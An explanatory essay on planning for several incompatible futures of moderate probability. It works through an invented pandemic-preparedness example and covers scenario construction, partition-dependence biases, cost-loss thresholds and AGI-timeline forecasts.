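# Planning when several incompatible futures are each fairly likely

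## Why a future that will probably not happen may still need a plan

Governments, armies, hospitals and companies all make contingency plans, which prepare them for events that may or may not happen. Planning is straightforward when one danger stands out, as when a town on a flood plain builds a levee. It is harder when several incompatible futures are possible, none of them is likely, and preparing for one would help little in the others.

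Suppose a planner gives two incompatible futures, A and B, a 20 percent chance each. Neither is likely to happen. The argument is that the planner may still have good reason to prepare for each one separately, much as Western planners in the Cold War prepared separately for different kinds of Soviet attack.

### The example and its terms

Suppose the planner is a health ministry official thinking about the next ten years. In both A and B, the next pandemic comes within that time. Influenza causes it in A, and a coronavirus causes it in B. The figures in this example are invented.

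A person's *credence* in a claim is the probability they give it, from 0 to 100 percent. The official's credence in A is 20 percent. This number describes the official's belief, so a colleague with other evidence may reasonably have a credence of 10 percent. Stating credences as numbers matters here because people can agree on a phrase while having different probabilities in mind. Friedman (2019) gives an example in *War and Chance*. In February 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had "a fair chance of ultimate success". High officials repeated that judgment for weeks while they debated whether to go ahead, but no one had a clear idea of what it meant.

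An event without precedent does not automatically have a fifty-fifty chance of happening. Some people claim this about, say, a total nuclear war in the next century, because they think such an event has no meaningful probability. In *Probability and Nuclear War*, Wiblin answers that the fastest way to expose the error is to ask them for three probabilities at once. This works well when the futures exclude one another. For example, someone might give a 50 percent chance each to an influenza pandemic coming first, a coronavirus pandemic coming first, and no pandemic at all. Those probabilities add up to 150 percent, but they cannot total more than 100.

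A *scenario* describes one way the future could go and stands for a group of similar futures. Scenario A includes influenza pandemics that start in spring or autumn, both mild and severe, and the 20 percent is the probability of the whole group. A and B are *incompatible scenarios*, meaning that at most one of them can happen, so we can add their probabilities to get a 40 percent chance that one or the other happens. If both could happen, the sum would count the overlap twice.

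The *residual* is the probability not assigned to any described scenario, here 60 percent. It covers pandemics from other pathogens as well as ten years with no pandemic. Nobody has worked out these possibilities in detail, and they have little in common except that they are neither A nor B.

Preparations also come in two kinds. A *dedicated plan* is made for one scenario and is of little use in the others. A stockpile of influenza antivirals, for example, does nothing against a coronavirus. A *general measure*, such as keeping spare hospital beds or a store of protective masks, helps in most scenarios, including ones that nobody has described.

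Finally, the *expected value* of a choice is what it is worth on average, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. If the antivirals cost 5 units, prevent 100 units of harm in A and do nothing otherwise, their expected value is 0.2 × 100 − 5 = 15. They are worth buying, even though they have an 80% chance of expiring unused.

### Two mistaken inferences

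It would be a mistake for the official to ignore A because it is 80 percent likely to be false, and then ignore B for the same reason. Each decision may seem reasonable alone, but together they leave the ministry with no dedicated plan for a 40 percent chance. If the official had described five incompatible scenarios at 20 percent each, covering every possibility, the same reasoning would dismiss all five, although one of them is certain to happen.

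Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety, argues that "no guarantee" is the wrong threshold for deciding whether to prepare for a risk. He was replying to a forum user who had argued that there was no guarantee of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, arriving within 30 years. Byrnes agreed that there was no guarantee. In Pascal's wager, as he describes it, people prepare for a risk because there is a slight chance that it will come true. He calls declining to prepare because there is a slight chance that it will *not* come true "the insane bizarro-world reversal of Pascal's wager". He compares this to leaving a space heater next to the curtains because there is no guarantee that it will burn the house down. He adds that a person who put the odds of an alien invasion at 50-50 would hardly go around as an "alien invasion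 risk skeptic".

The comparison with Pascal also addresses a common suspicion about the argument for planning, that it could justify spending money on any frightening story. That suspicion is justified for arguments based on a one-in-a-billion chance of an enormous loss. But A has a one-in-five chance of happening, and households buy insurance against fires that are far less likely.

Institutions can write the mistake into their rules. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) criticises the British government's risk register, and the National Security Risk Assessment underneath it, for this. Both require an estimate of likelihood, cover only the near future and exclude risks below a minimum likelihood. The paper objects that this excludes by definition the hard-to-anticipate scenarios that AI will bring. A minimum likelihood also makes the result depend on how finely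 scenarios are divided. If scenario A is split into ten versions at 2 percent each, all ten may fall below a minimum that A would have cleared easily. No government can prepare for everything, so the list needs some cut-off, but one based on both probability and harm would be less likely to exclude the cases that matter.

The other mistaken inference is that the official should prepare only for the most likely future. In the example, the residual has the highest probability, at 60 percent, but the possibilities in it are too different for one dedicated plan to cover. If none of them has a probability above 5 percent, A and B tie as the most likely single futures. If a minor piece of news then moves A to 21 percent and B to 19, an official following this rule would spend the whole budget on A, with a 79 percent chance that the ministry had prepared for the wrong future.

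The rule does hold in some settings, which probably explains its appeal. When guessing random digits, of which 80 percent are ones and 20 percent are zeros, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which is right 80 percent of the time. Someone who mixes the guesses in proportion, four ones to every zero, is right only 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). But a guess is useful only if it is correct, and making one guess rules out making the other, whereas the ministry can buy influenza drugs and pay for coronavirus vaccine research in the same year. If it could afford only one of them, and the two cost the same and would save the same, then backing the likelier scenario would be right.

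The economist Robin Hanson met the second inference in criticism of his own work. He wrote a book about a future in which the first broadly human-level AI consists of brain emulations, or software copies of human brains. *Why Does Research Clump?* quotes his complaint that people kept growing indignant with him "for studying the wrong scenario", because they expected more familiar kinds of AI to come first. Anders Sandberg sets out Hanson's reply in *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?* Hanson argued that perhaps a hundred times more people were working on the standard scenario than on his, while the standard scenario was probably not a hundred times likelier. The first people to study a neglected scenario can also make the easiest discoveries. He concluded that attention should be spread more evenly than the probabilities are, so his scenario could be worth studying even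 if his critics were right that another was likelier.

Planning around one favoured future also harms later judgment. Brookings' *Rise of the Futurists* (2020) discusses anchoring, the tendency to base every later estimate of a risk on the first one without going back to check it. Anchoring is more likely, according to the same study, when planning relies on a single scenario. So an official who prepares only for influenza may be slower to notice that influenza is no longer the best guess.

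### What to expect and what to have ready

Both mistakes come from assuming that a plan must be based on a single forecast. Only one of several incompatible futures can happen, but it can make sense to prepare for more than one. Two colleagues who disagree about whether A or B is more likely can therefore agree on a budget that covers preparations for both.

Defence planners may argue about how probable a contingency is, but they do not wait for agreement before they develop a response, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). They look for scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and require preparation. The review recommends the same approach to AGI, where forecasters still disagree about timing. In early 2026, prediction markets and models based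 on computing power put the central date in the 2030s, while the latest large survey of experts gave a median of 2047 for a closely related milestone. Differing definitions explain some of that spread, but people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, also reached very different conclusions.

A forecast does not settle what to do, even if everybody accepts it. Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20 percent chance still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. The decision also depends on which outcomes the planner cares about, which actions are feasible, the financial and political constraints, and how much risk the planner will accept. Two officials could therefore both accept the example's probabilities of 20, 20 and 60 percent and reasonably buy different things.

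*Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an essay about existential risks from AI (those that threaten humanity's survival or long-term future), argues that neither expertise in AI nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions in this field. It proposes that strategists complement forecasting by evaluating each strategy across several plausible futures. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* argues similarly that national security leaders need to be ready to adapt their plans, whether they are bullish or bearish about AI, because no one can know its exact path with certainty.

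It is less clear how far planning can do without probabilities. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* does not rely on point forecasts, and gives this as the reason its method can cover what the British register misses. It also concedes that its current library of scenarios fits a world of AI "Take-off" better than one of "Slow Burn", so the choice of scenarios already reflects a view about what is coming. The word "plausible" in the defence planners' test also expresses a rough probability without giving a number. The health official does not need to know whether A is likelier than B, but does need to know that A's probability is nearer to 20 percent than to 0.02 percent, because at the lower figure the antivirals from the example would lose money.

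### Where the argument comes from

The version of this argument with two credences of 20 percent and the Cold War comparison has no confirmed author, though its parts are easier to trace. Hanson claims in his reply to his critics that a less likely scenario can deserve work of its own. He was discussing how a whole community of thinkers spreads its attention, whereas the argument here concerns what one planner should have ready.

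In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes states flatly that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will never grow into superintelligence, which he expects to come from a different kind of AI. But he adds that he could be wrong and does not want to discourage "contingency-planning" for the possibility that they will. He goes further than the two-times-20-percent argument in one respect, because he leaves room for plans for a scenario he does not expect at all. However, he gives no probability for that scenario and does not work out how much preparation it deserves.

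### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on three conditions that its short form omits. The pandemic example was built to meet all three, so nothing so far shows that every scenario with a 20 percent chance needs its own plan.

The stakes have to be large. If an influenza pandemic would do only 10 units of preventable harm, the antivirals would have an expected value of 0.2 × 10 − 5 = −3, and the ministry should not buy them. High stakes can also justify planning for a scenario much less likely than A. Sarma and colleagues say that events such as a conflict over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001 require comprehensive planning because of their potential consequences, even if people think they are unlikely.

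The case for separate plans depends on how much the preparations differ. *Computational Scenario-based Capability Planning* (2009) gives a small military example in which they do differ. Three factors that could shape future operations are each set at a high, medium or low level, which makes 27 combinations. Analysis identifies three of these as plausible futures, and a plan that suits one of the three does not fit another. The example is hypothetical, and the paper acknowledges that real uncertainty is far harder to capture. Sarma and colleagues say that planning for harder and more inconvenient scenarios has often produced tools that also serve well in easier ones. To the extent that this holds, one plan for the harder scenario may cover both. This helps less with A and B, because neither is an easier version of the other and the drugs for one do not treat the other.

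Finally, there has to be too little time to prepare once the future is known. If the ministry could wait for the first patients, identify the virus and fill its warehouses within a week, waiting would be the better policy, because the ministry would never pay for the wrong drug. It can't do this because preparations have a *lead time*, the time they need before they work. Byrnes considers a rule for when to start preparing for AGI, which is to estimate the lead time and how far off the danger is, and begin on the day the two are equal. He calls this "a terrible model" because, he argues, nobody knows either quantity until it is too late. He advises starting at once on whatever work is already possible. This advice is easiest to accept when early work takes few resources or is useful in any case, and harder when a stockpile expires or a year's delay would show which stockpile to buy.

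A plan can also fail because its lead time is too long. A vaccine programme that needs eight years would not be ready for a pandemic that comes in three. Some credible forecasters, including leaders of frontier AI laboratories, expect AGI within one to four years, and Sarma and colleagues accept that on such a schedule events may overtake much of the institutional preparation they recommend. They take this as a reason for urgency. It is also a reason to check whether each dedicated plan could be finished before its scenario arrives.

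## Describing the scenarios and giving them probabilities

The health official started with a finished list of scenarios: an influenza pandemic, a coronavirus pandemic, and everything else. Real planners have to write the list themselves. Their choice of scenarios affects which plans they consider, and experiments show that it also affects the probabilities they assign.

### Drawing up the list

A planner begins by listing the uncertainties that would change what they do. Convergence Analysis's *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* calls these "strategic parameters". The official's list would include the kind of pathogen, because different pathogens need different drugs, but not the season in which the pandemic starts if the ministry would buy the same things for spring as for autumn. Anything the ministry controls, such as the size of its own stockpile, is a decision rather than an uncertainty.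 A hospital would treat the ministry's stockpile as an uncertainty, so two organisations facing the same pandemic can reasonably have different lists.

The next step is to combine the possible values. Suppose the official distinguishes four outcomes (influenza, a coronavirus, another pathogen, no pandemic), two levels of severity and two seasons. That makes 16 combinations. Severity and season don't apply if there is no pandemic, so the four combinations without one count as a single future, which leaves 13. Ignoring the season leaves seven. If the ministry would make the same purchases for a mild pandemic as for a severe one, it can merge those too, which leaves four. The official then names influenza and coronavirus as scenarios and puts the other two outcomes in the residual.

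Two futures belong in the same scenario if they call for the same preparations, however different they look. For example, an influenza pandemic could start naturally or with a laboratory accident, but the same antivirals might work in both cases.

The number of combinations grows very quickly. Ten factors with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations, and a planner who spent one minute on each would need more than 18 years without a break. Looking for pairs of values that cannot occur together is much faster. Ten factors form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, so the planner has 1,125 judgments to make. The first impossible pair found removes 390,625 combinations.

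Planners who work on AI have already faced too many combinations of variables. Convergence Analysis describes a study of EU competition law by Hua and Belfield, in which the variables combine in 486 ways. Hua and Belfield considered nearly every variable separately, which is manageable but can hide the effects of combinations. For example, someone might prefer AGI to arrive in 20 years rather than five, but prefer five if it turned out to be easy to make AI safe.

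Kilian and colleagues, whose work the same review describes, considered 14 factors with 47 possible values in total, which gave 15,116,544 combinations. They asked experts to forecast each factor, then used a computational method called general morphological analysis to find four scenarios that best represented clusters in the answers. Four scenarios are few enough to plan with, but they are based on expert opinion, so as predictions they can be no better than those opinions.

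### A detailed story stands for a group of futures

Planners often write a scenario as a story because they can more easily check whether a plan would work in a particular sequence of events. But every added detail makes the exact story less likely, so its probability is a poor guide to whether they should plan for it.

In *The Age of Em*, his book about brain emulations ("ems"), Robin Hanson puts the chance that events will go exactly as he describes at "much less than one in a thousand". But he intends the story as the centre of a cluster of similar scenarios. He expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10 percent whether or not they hold. Anders Sandberg quotes these figures in a review of the book.

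The first figure is not a good reason to dismiss the book, because nobody plans for one exact story. The 10 percent figure is Hanson's estimate of how often his own work will be useful, which is a looser standard than the scenario coming true. A future could resemble both his scenario and somebody else's closely enough to count toward both, so a planner could not add their probabilities. Before listing ems among incompatible scenarios, a planner would have to state which futures count as em futures.

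*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, tells a detailed story in which AI automates AI research during 2027 and then improves rapidly. Many readers misread 2027 as the date the authors expected. The authors explain in a note that the story shows "something like our mode", while their medians for the arrival of AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035.

The mode is the most likely single year, and the median is the date by which the event has a 50 percent chance of having happened. As an invented example, suppose someone gives AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving before 2027, 18 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 12 percent in 2029, and a smaller chance in each later year. The mode is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, when the probabilities add up to 50 percent. A story in which AGI arrives in 2027 would use the most likely year and still have an 82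 percent chance of being wrong about the date.

The gap between the story's date and Kokotajlo's median opened partly by accident. His median was 2027 when the project began and had moved to 2028 by publication. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post on a co-author's blog, the team left the story in 2027 because it was still his modal year and because changing it would have been annoying. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes several newspapers for later comparing the old mode with newer medians, which exaggerated how far the team had changed their minds.

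Kokotajlo and his colleagues revised their forecasts in both directions. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that his median for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. These milestones differ, so the dates do not form a single series. Even so, a planner who had dropped the 2027 scenario in January because the median was years later would have had to bring it back before the end of the year.

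A scenario made up of the most likely event at every step is not a typical future either. Lifland explains why in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026). If each month has a 3 percent chance of an extraordinary event, the most likely outcome in any month is that none occurs, so a scenario written this way never includes one. Over three years, however, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67 percent. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably contained too few surprises. He adds that including more would have given critics more to object to, because each particular surprise is very unlikely.

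### How the list changes the numbers

Adding detail to a story makes it less probable but can make it seem more probable. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called this the conjunction fallacy. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* recounts one of their experiments, held at a forecasting congress in July 1982 with 115 professional analysts from industry, universities and research institutes. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The second group gave higher estimates. This cannot be right, because every future with both events includes a suspension.

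Each analyst saw only one statement, so none contradicted themselves. The invasion also gave the second group a reason for the suspension, which the first group had to think of for themselves. These points may excuse the analysts, but a planning team that writes a vivid story for influenza and one line for coronavirus may still come to believe that influenza is more likely. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, likewise warn that fictional scenarios of AI in war will seem more likely the more events they contain.

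A related effect appears when people divide a possibility into parts. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. In their model, each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of one possibility against its alternative is

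support for the possibility ÷ (support for the possibility + support for the alternative).

Naming the parts of a possibility tends to increase its total support. Suppose influenza has a support of 2 and "anything else" has 6, so the official judges influenza to be 2 ÷ 8 = 25 percent likely. The official then splits "anything else" into a coronavirus (3), another pathogen (2) and no pandemic (3). Its support rises to 8, and the probability of influenza falls to 2 ÷ 10 = 20 percent, although the official has learned nothing about influenza. As predicted, judged probability in the experiments rose when the researchers named the parts of the possibility in question and fell when they named the parts of the alternative.

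People underestimate the residual scenario most, because by definition nobody has unpacked it. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with fault trees, which are diagrams of the reasons a system might fail. They asked people how likely different causes were when a car would not start, and gave some of them a tree with several causes removed. Those causes now belonged under "all other causes", so its probability should have risen by their combined probability. It rose by less, and the rest went to the causes still on the tree. The experts they tested made the same error as the novices. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave physicians brief descriptions of patients and found that they, too, discounted possibilities the question did not name.

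Craig Fox and Robert Clemen offered a more general explanation in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). People start by giving every possibility on a list an equal probability, such as 20 percent each for five possibilities, then adjust too little for what they know. Fox and Clemen call this starting point the "ignorance prior" and the resulting bias *partition dependence*, because the answers depend on how the possibilities are divided up. They tested this explanation in five studies.

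*Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) describes a study of members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study or practise exactly this kind of estimation. They estimated the probability that the society's membership in five years would fall within each of five ranges. Only the last range was above 1,000 for one group, while four of the five were above 1,000 for the other. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12 percent in the first group and 27 percent in the second.

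Knowledge of the subject reduces the bias. Fox and Clemen asked business students where two stock indices would close at the end of the year. For the Jakarta index, about which the students knew almost nothing, the median probability of a close at 4,000 or below was 25 percent when this was one of four listed ranges, and 75 percent when it was split into three of the four. Students would give the same answers if they assigned every range equal probability. For the more familiar NASDAQ, the medians were 25 and 50 percent, so the effect was smaller, but the probability still doubled.

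The wording of a question can suggest a way to partition the possibilities, even when it doesn't list them. Fox and Rottenstreich asked Chicago undergraduates for the probability that next Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the week, and the median answer was 30 percent. When they asked for the probability that the week's highest temperature would fall on Sunday, the median was 15 percent, close to one in seven. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a later replication with 603 participants, mostly succeeded, but the effects were weaker and some of the original studies did not replicate. The broad finding looks sound, but the early experiments are probably a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere.

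These explanations have different implications for planners. If unpacking works by bringing forgotten possibilities to mind, mentioning them should be enough to raise the estimate. Fox and Clemen tested this using estimates of which business school would top the next ranking. Naming several well-known schools on a single line did not raise the total probability given to schools other than Wharton, but giving each of them its own line did. On this evidence, an official who writes "everything else, including bacteria and unknown viruses" may still underestimate the probability of that category.

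A probability of 20 percent can come largely from how the list of scenarios is divided. Suppose an official, on full reflection, would give influenza 15 percent, coronavirus 15 percent and everything else 70 percent, but writes down numbers halfway between these and an equal share for each line. With three lines, the equal share is 33 percent, so the official writes 24 percent for each virus and 52 percent for the rest. If the official splits the rest into four lines, the equal share falls to 17 percent, each virus gets 16 percent, and the four other lines get 68 percent between them. The halfway weighting is only an illustration, but *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, a paper on reducing this effect (partition dependence), starts from a model of the same form. A planner who gives five scenarios 20 percent each should be especially suspicious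 of those numbers, since someone who knew nothing about the scenarios would give the same answer.

### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

Many scenario planners would take these experiments as a reason to leave probabilities out. The oil company Shell, whose planners made scenarios popular in business in the 1970s, traditionally presents its scenarios without probabilities, partly because managers who see them may prepare only for the most likely scenario. Much of the research on *deep uncertainty* also avoids probabilities. Uncertainty is deep when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or how the system works.

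*How to think about an uncertain future*, a forum post by the pseudonymous weeatquince (2020), argues against relying on estimates of likelihood. Estimates for rare events can be wrong by several orders of magnitude, yet calculations based on them look precise. Arguing about likelihood also takes time that people could spend on reducing the damage. According to the post, good practice in finance mostly dropped likelihood estimates after the 2008 financial crisis. Firms now assume that every risk they list could happen, and compare risks by the size of the harm and how vulnerable the firm is. For each risk, they describe the worst case with and without preparation, so that managers can see how much damage they are still accepting. The writer calls these histories hazy and gives no data on whether the firms that changed did better.

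The evidence that the probabilities themselves are poor is stronger, at least for AI. Convergence Analysis cites a large survey in which AI experts gave substantially different answers depending on how the question was phrased. It also cites a tournament in which specialists and skilled forecasters debated the risk of human extinction from AI for months without coming closer to agreement. Another danger is that people round low probabilities down to zero. Montgomery and Nelson give the example of US agencies that did not act on warnings about aircraft being used as weapons before September 2001, because they thought the plot highly unlikely.

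Decision analysts and forecasters reply that a planner who divides a budget has already used probabilities. Suppose the ministry buys the influenza antivirals, which cost 5 units and would prevent 100 units of harm, but refuses a coronavirus programme with the same cost and benefit. The antivirals are worth buying only if influenza is at least 5 percent likely, and the refusal makes sense only if coronavirus is less than 5 percent likely. The ministry should check whether anyone there believes this before it spends the money.

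This reply is correct, but its supporters sometimes overstate what it proves. The purchase shows only that the ministry acts as if the probability of influenza were above 5 percent, which is much less precise than a point estimate. Even that follows only if the ministry is trying to maximise expected value and agrees on the harms. It might have refused the coronavirus programme because the law forbade it or because the minister disliked the contractor.

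Planners who leave out probabilities can still be influenced by which scenarios are on the list. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe experiments in which Benartzi and Thaler asked university employees to divide retirement savings between two funds, without stating any probabilities. One group was offered a stock fund and a bond fund, another a stock fund and a mixed fund, and a third the mixed fund and a bond fund. The most common answer in all three groups was an even split. Because the mixed fund was half stocks, this put 50, 75 or 25 percent of the money into stocks, depending only on which funds were offered. A ministry that divides its budget among scenarios without discussing how likely they are may also be letting the list determine the split. Stating a probability for each scenario would at least let colleagues challenge it.

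Planners who ignore likelihood can also prepare for the most frightening scenario. Montgomery and Nelson report Nancy Kanwisher's observation that 90 percent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely.

How much planners need probabilities depends on the decision. When one measure would help in every scenario at an acceptable cost, they can adopt it without settling the probabilities. Robust Decision Making, a method that tests plans against many modelled futures, is designed to look for such measures first. Probabilities matter more when each plan helps in only one future, because the plans compete for the same money. Convergence Analysis favours scenario planning, but it expects most strategies to work in some scenarios and fail in others, and says planners will then have to decide which group of scenarios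 is likelier. A range such as 10 to 25 percent is often enough to make that decision.

### Checking the numbers

A planner who does use probabilities can test how much they depend on the list of scenarios, as the official's estimates in the invented example above illustrate.

1. Estimate the probabilities under the first list. The official writes 24 percent for influenza, 24 percent for coronavirus and 52 percent for everything else.
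2. Estimate them again under a second list that divides the possibilities differently. With the residual split into four lines, influenza and coronavirus get 16 percent each. It is better to ask a colleague who has not seen the first answers, because the official will remember them.
3. Estimate the residual directly. The question is "How likely is it that neither of these pandemics happens?", and the official should answer it without subtracting the other numbers from 100. Suppose the answer is 65 percent.
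4. Make the total 100 percent. The first estimates for the two viruses and the direct estimate of the residual add up to 24 + 24 + 65 = 113.

Unless the official has a reason to distrust the direct estimate of the residual, it is better to keep it at 65 percent and reduce each virus to 17.5 percent. Scaling all three numbers down in proportion would give about 21, 21 and 58 percent, which takes 7 points from the residual, and people already tend to underrate that. The experiments give a reason for each of these steps, but they did not test the whole procedure, and the procedure cannot supply knowledge that the official lacks.

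The official should also keep the range from 16 to 24 percent and check whether it affects any decision. The antivirals are worth buying at either end because they break even at 5 percent. A programme that cost 20 units and prevented the same 100 units of harm would break even at 20 percent, so it would be worth buying under the first list but not the second. The official needs better evidence about influenza before paying for that programme.

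## Deciding whether a scenario needs its own plan

The health official now has a list of scenarios with a rough probability for each, and must decide which ones need their own plans. The break-even points in the earlier examples, such as 5 percent for the antivirals, all come from one rule.

### The threshold

A dedicated plan costs the same whichever future arrives, but it prevents a loss only if its own scenario happens. If that scenario has probability p, the plan's net value is

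p × loss prevented − cost.

The plan pays when this is above zero, which means when

p > cost ÷ loss prevented.

In a new example with invented numbers, a plan for influenza (A) and a plan for a coronavirus (B) each cost 4 units. Each plan prevents a loss of 50 units in its own scenario and no loss in any other, so it is worth making if the probability of its scenario is above the threshold of 4 ÷ 50 = 8 percent. Both scenarios have a probability of 20 percent, so each plan has an expected net benefit of 0.2 × 50 − 4 = 6 units.

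The ministry could also pay for a general measure, such as spare hospital beds, which would help even in an ordinary bad winter. It also costs 4, and it prevents a loss of 10 in every future. The table gives the result of each choice compared with doing nothing.

| Preparation | A happens (20%) | B happens (20%) | Neither happens (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for A | 46 | −4 | −4 | 6 |
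| Plan for B | −4 | 46 | −4 | 6 |
| Both plans | 42 | 42 | −8 | 12 |
| General measure | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| All three | 48 | 48 | −2 | 18 |

The influenza plan and the spare beds have the same average value, but they would look very different to an auditor ten years later. The spare beds always show a net gain, while the influenza plan shows a net loss four times out of five. A ministry that judged the plan by that record would wrongly cancel it.

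The bottom row assumes that the benefits can be added together. But the spare beds might save some of the same patients as the influenza plan. If all 10 units that the beds save in A are among the plan's 50, the plan adds only 40 once the beds exist. Its value then falls to 0.2 × 40 − 4 = 4, and its threshold rises to 10 percent. The loss prevented should therefore include only what the plan adds to existing preparations.

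The rule also assumes the probabilities are fixed, which is reasonable for a virus but not for an enemy who can see the preparations and change plans.

### The same rule in weather forecasting

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model. *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European weather centre ECMWF, traces it to work by Ångström in 1922. For example, treating a road for ice costs C, and leaving it untreated costs L if ice forms. The road is worth treating when the probability of ice exceeds C ÷ L. *GenCast* (2023), which introduced an AI weather model, gives the same rule for extreme weather.

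Forecasters also use the model to calculate a forecast's relative economic value, which is 0 for a forecast no more useful than the long-run frequency of the event and 1 for a perfect forecast. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) reports this measure for AI weather forecasts, and *MW-Nowcast* (2026) reports it for AI forecasts of extreme rain over the next six hours.

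Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation*, applied the method to influenza. Their decision-maker chooses at the start of each season whether to prepare for a severe one, for example with a vaccination campaign. They had forecasts for seven American seasons, one of which was severe. The most valuable model gave that season a 54.5 percent chance of being severe. It gave one of the milder seasons 38.5 percent and the other five less than 10 percent each. Historically, 32 percent of seasons were severe.

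Suppose preparing costs 3 and being unprepared for a severe season costs 10, so the threshold for preparing is 30 percent. An official who relied on the historical frequency would have prepared in all seven seasons and spent 21. One who used that model would have prepared twice and spent 6. If preparing had cost 6, neither official would ever have prepared, and the model would have been worth nothing to them. Seven seasons are too few to establish that the model is good, but the example shows why a better forecast helps only if it changes a decision.

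Common accuracy scores treat overestimates and underestimates of the same size alike, but Gerlee and colleagues show that the resulting expenses can differ. Suppose the true probability of A in the ministry's table is 20 percent but the official believes it is 5 percent. The official skips the plan, and the ministry gives up 6 on average. If the true probability is 5 percent and the official believes it is 20 percent, the ministry buys a plan worth 0.05 × 50 − 4 = −1.5 on average, a loss one quarter as large as the loss from the underestimate.

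Weather forecasters make forecasts every day, so they can correct their probabilities when ice forms more often than they predicted. The official will see perhaps one pandemic in ten years and cannot correct the 20 percent estimate in this way. However, the threshold is far below 20 percent, so the plan would lose money only if the estimate were more than two and a half times the true probability.

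### When the plan for A makes B worse

So far the plan for A has been useless in B, but it could also do harm there. Suppose the influenza programme takes over the only laboratory that could develop coronavirus tests, which adds 30 to the loss in B. The plan's result in B falls from −4 to −34, and its average value becomes

0.2 × 50 − 0.2 × 30 − 4 = 0.

The value of the influenza plan now depends on how likely a coronavirus is. If the probability of B fell to 10 percent, the plan would be worth 10 − 3 − 4 = 3, even if nothing about influenza had changed. The ministry may also be able to remove the conflict by buying a second laboratory. The average harm in B is 0.2 × 30 = 6, so the laboratory would be worth buying at any price below 6.

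Harm that occurs in every future, by contrast, belongs in the plan's cost. Gerlee and colleagues mention that many hospitals added beds early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which reduced planned care such as elective surgery. If postponed operations added 6 to the plan's cost of 4, the threshold would rise from 8 to 20 percent, and the plan for A would only break even.

### Waiting for a warning

The official may not have to decide today. Suppose that if A is coming, there is a chance w that the ministry learns this early enough to make the whole plan at the same cost. If the official waits, the ministry spends nothing in futures without A, but it has no plan if the warning comes too late. A happens with probability 0.2, and a plan made in time is then worth 50 − 4 = 46. Waiting is therefore worth

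0.2 × w × 46 = 9.2w.

Planning in advance is worth 6, so it is the better choice unless w exceeds 6 ÷ 9.2, or about 65 percent.

Waiting is more attractive when the scenario is less likely. If A had a probability of 10 percent, planning in advance would be worth 1, and waiting would be better if the chance of a timely warning were above 22 percent. If A had a probability of 50 percent, the chance of a timely warning would have to exceed 91 percent for waiting to be better.

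These figures favor waiting, because they assume that a rushed plan costs no more than an early one and works as well. If the rushed plan cost 10, w would have to exceed 75 percent. If it cost 4 but prevented a loss of only 25, waiting would be worth at most 4.2, which would not justify it even if a warning were certain. If false alarms led the ministry to start the plan in a quarter of the futures where A does not happen, it would waste 0.8 on average, and w would have to exceed 74 percent.

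Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast*, extended the cost-loss model to decisions of this kind. They consider an outdoor event planned for Saturday. The organiser can cancel on Thursday for a small charge or wait for Friday's better forecast and risk a larger one. Suppose, with invented figures, that cancelling costs 30 on Thursday and 40 on Friday, and that rain costs 100 if the event goes ahead. Thursday's forecast gives a 50 percent chance of rain, and Friday's is equally likely to give 90 or 10 percent.

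The simple rule favours cancelling on Thursday, because 50 percent is above the threshold of 30. But an organiser who waits will either cancel on Friday for 40, or go ahead with a 10 percent chance of losing 100. The average cost of waiting is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25, so waiting is better. If cancelling on Thursday cost only 20, the organiser should cancel at once. The decision depends on both the forecast and how much it is likely to change.

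Jewson and colleagues tested their method on simulated forecasts, where it always did at least as well as several simpler rules. On real temperature forecasts it did better overall, although the best simple rule beat it under some settings. They could measure how much forecasts usually change from one day to the next, but the health official has no such record for pandemics and can only estimate w.

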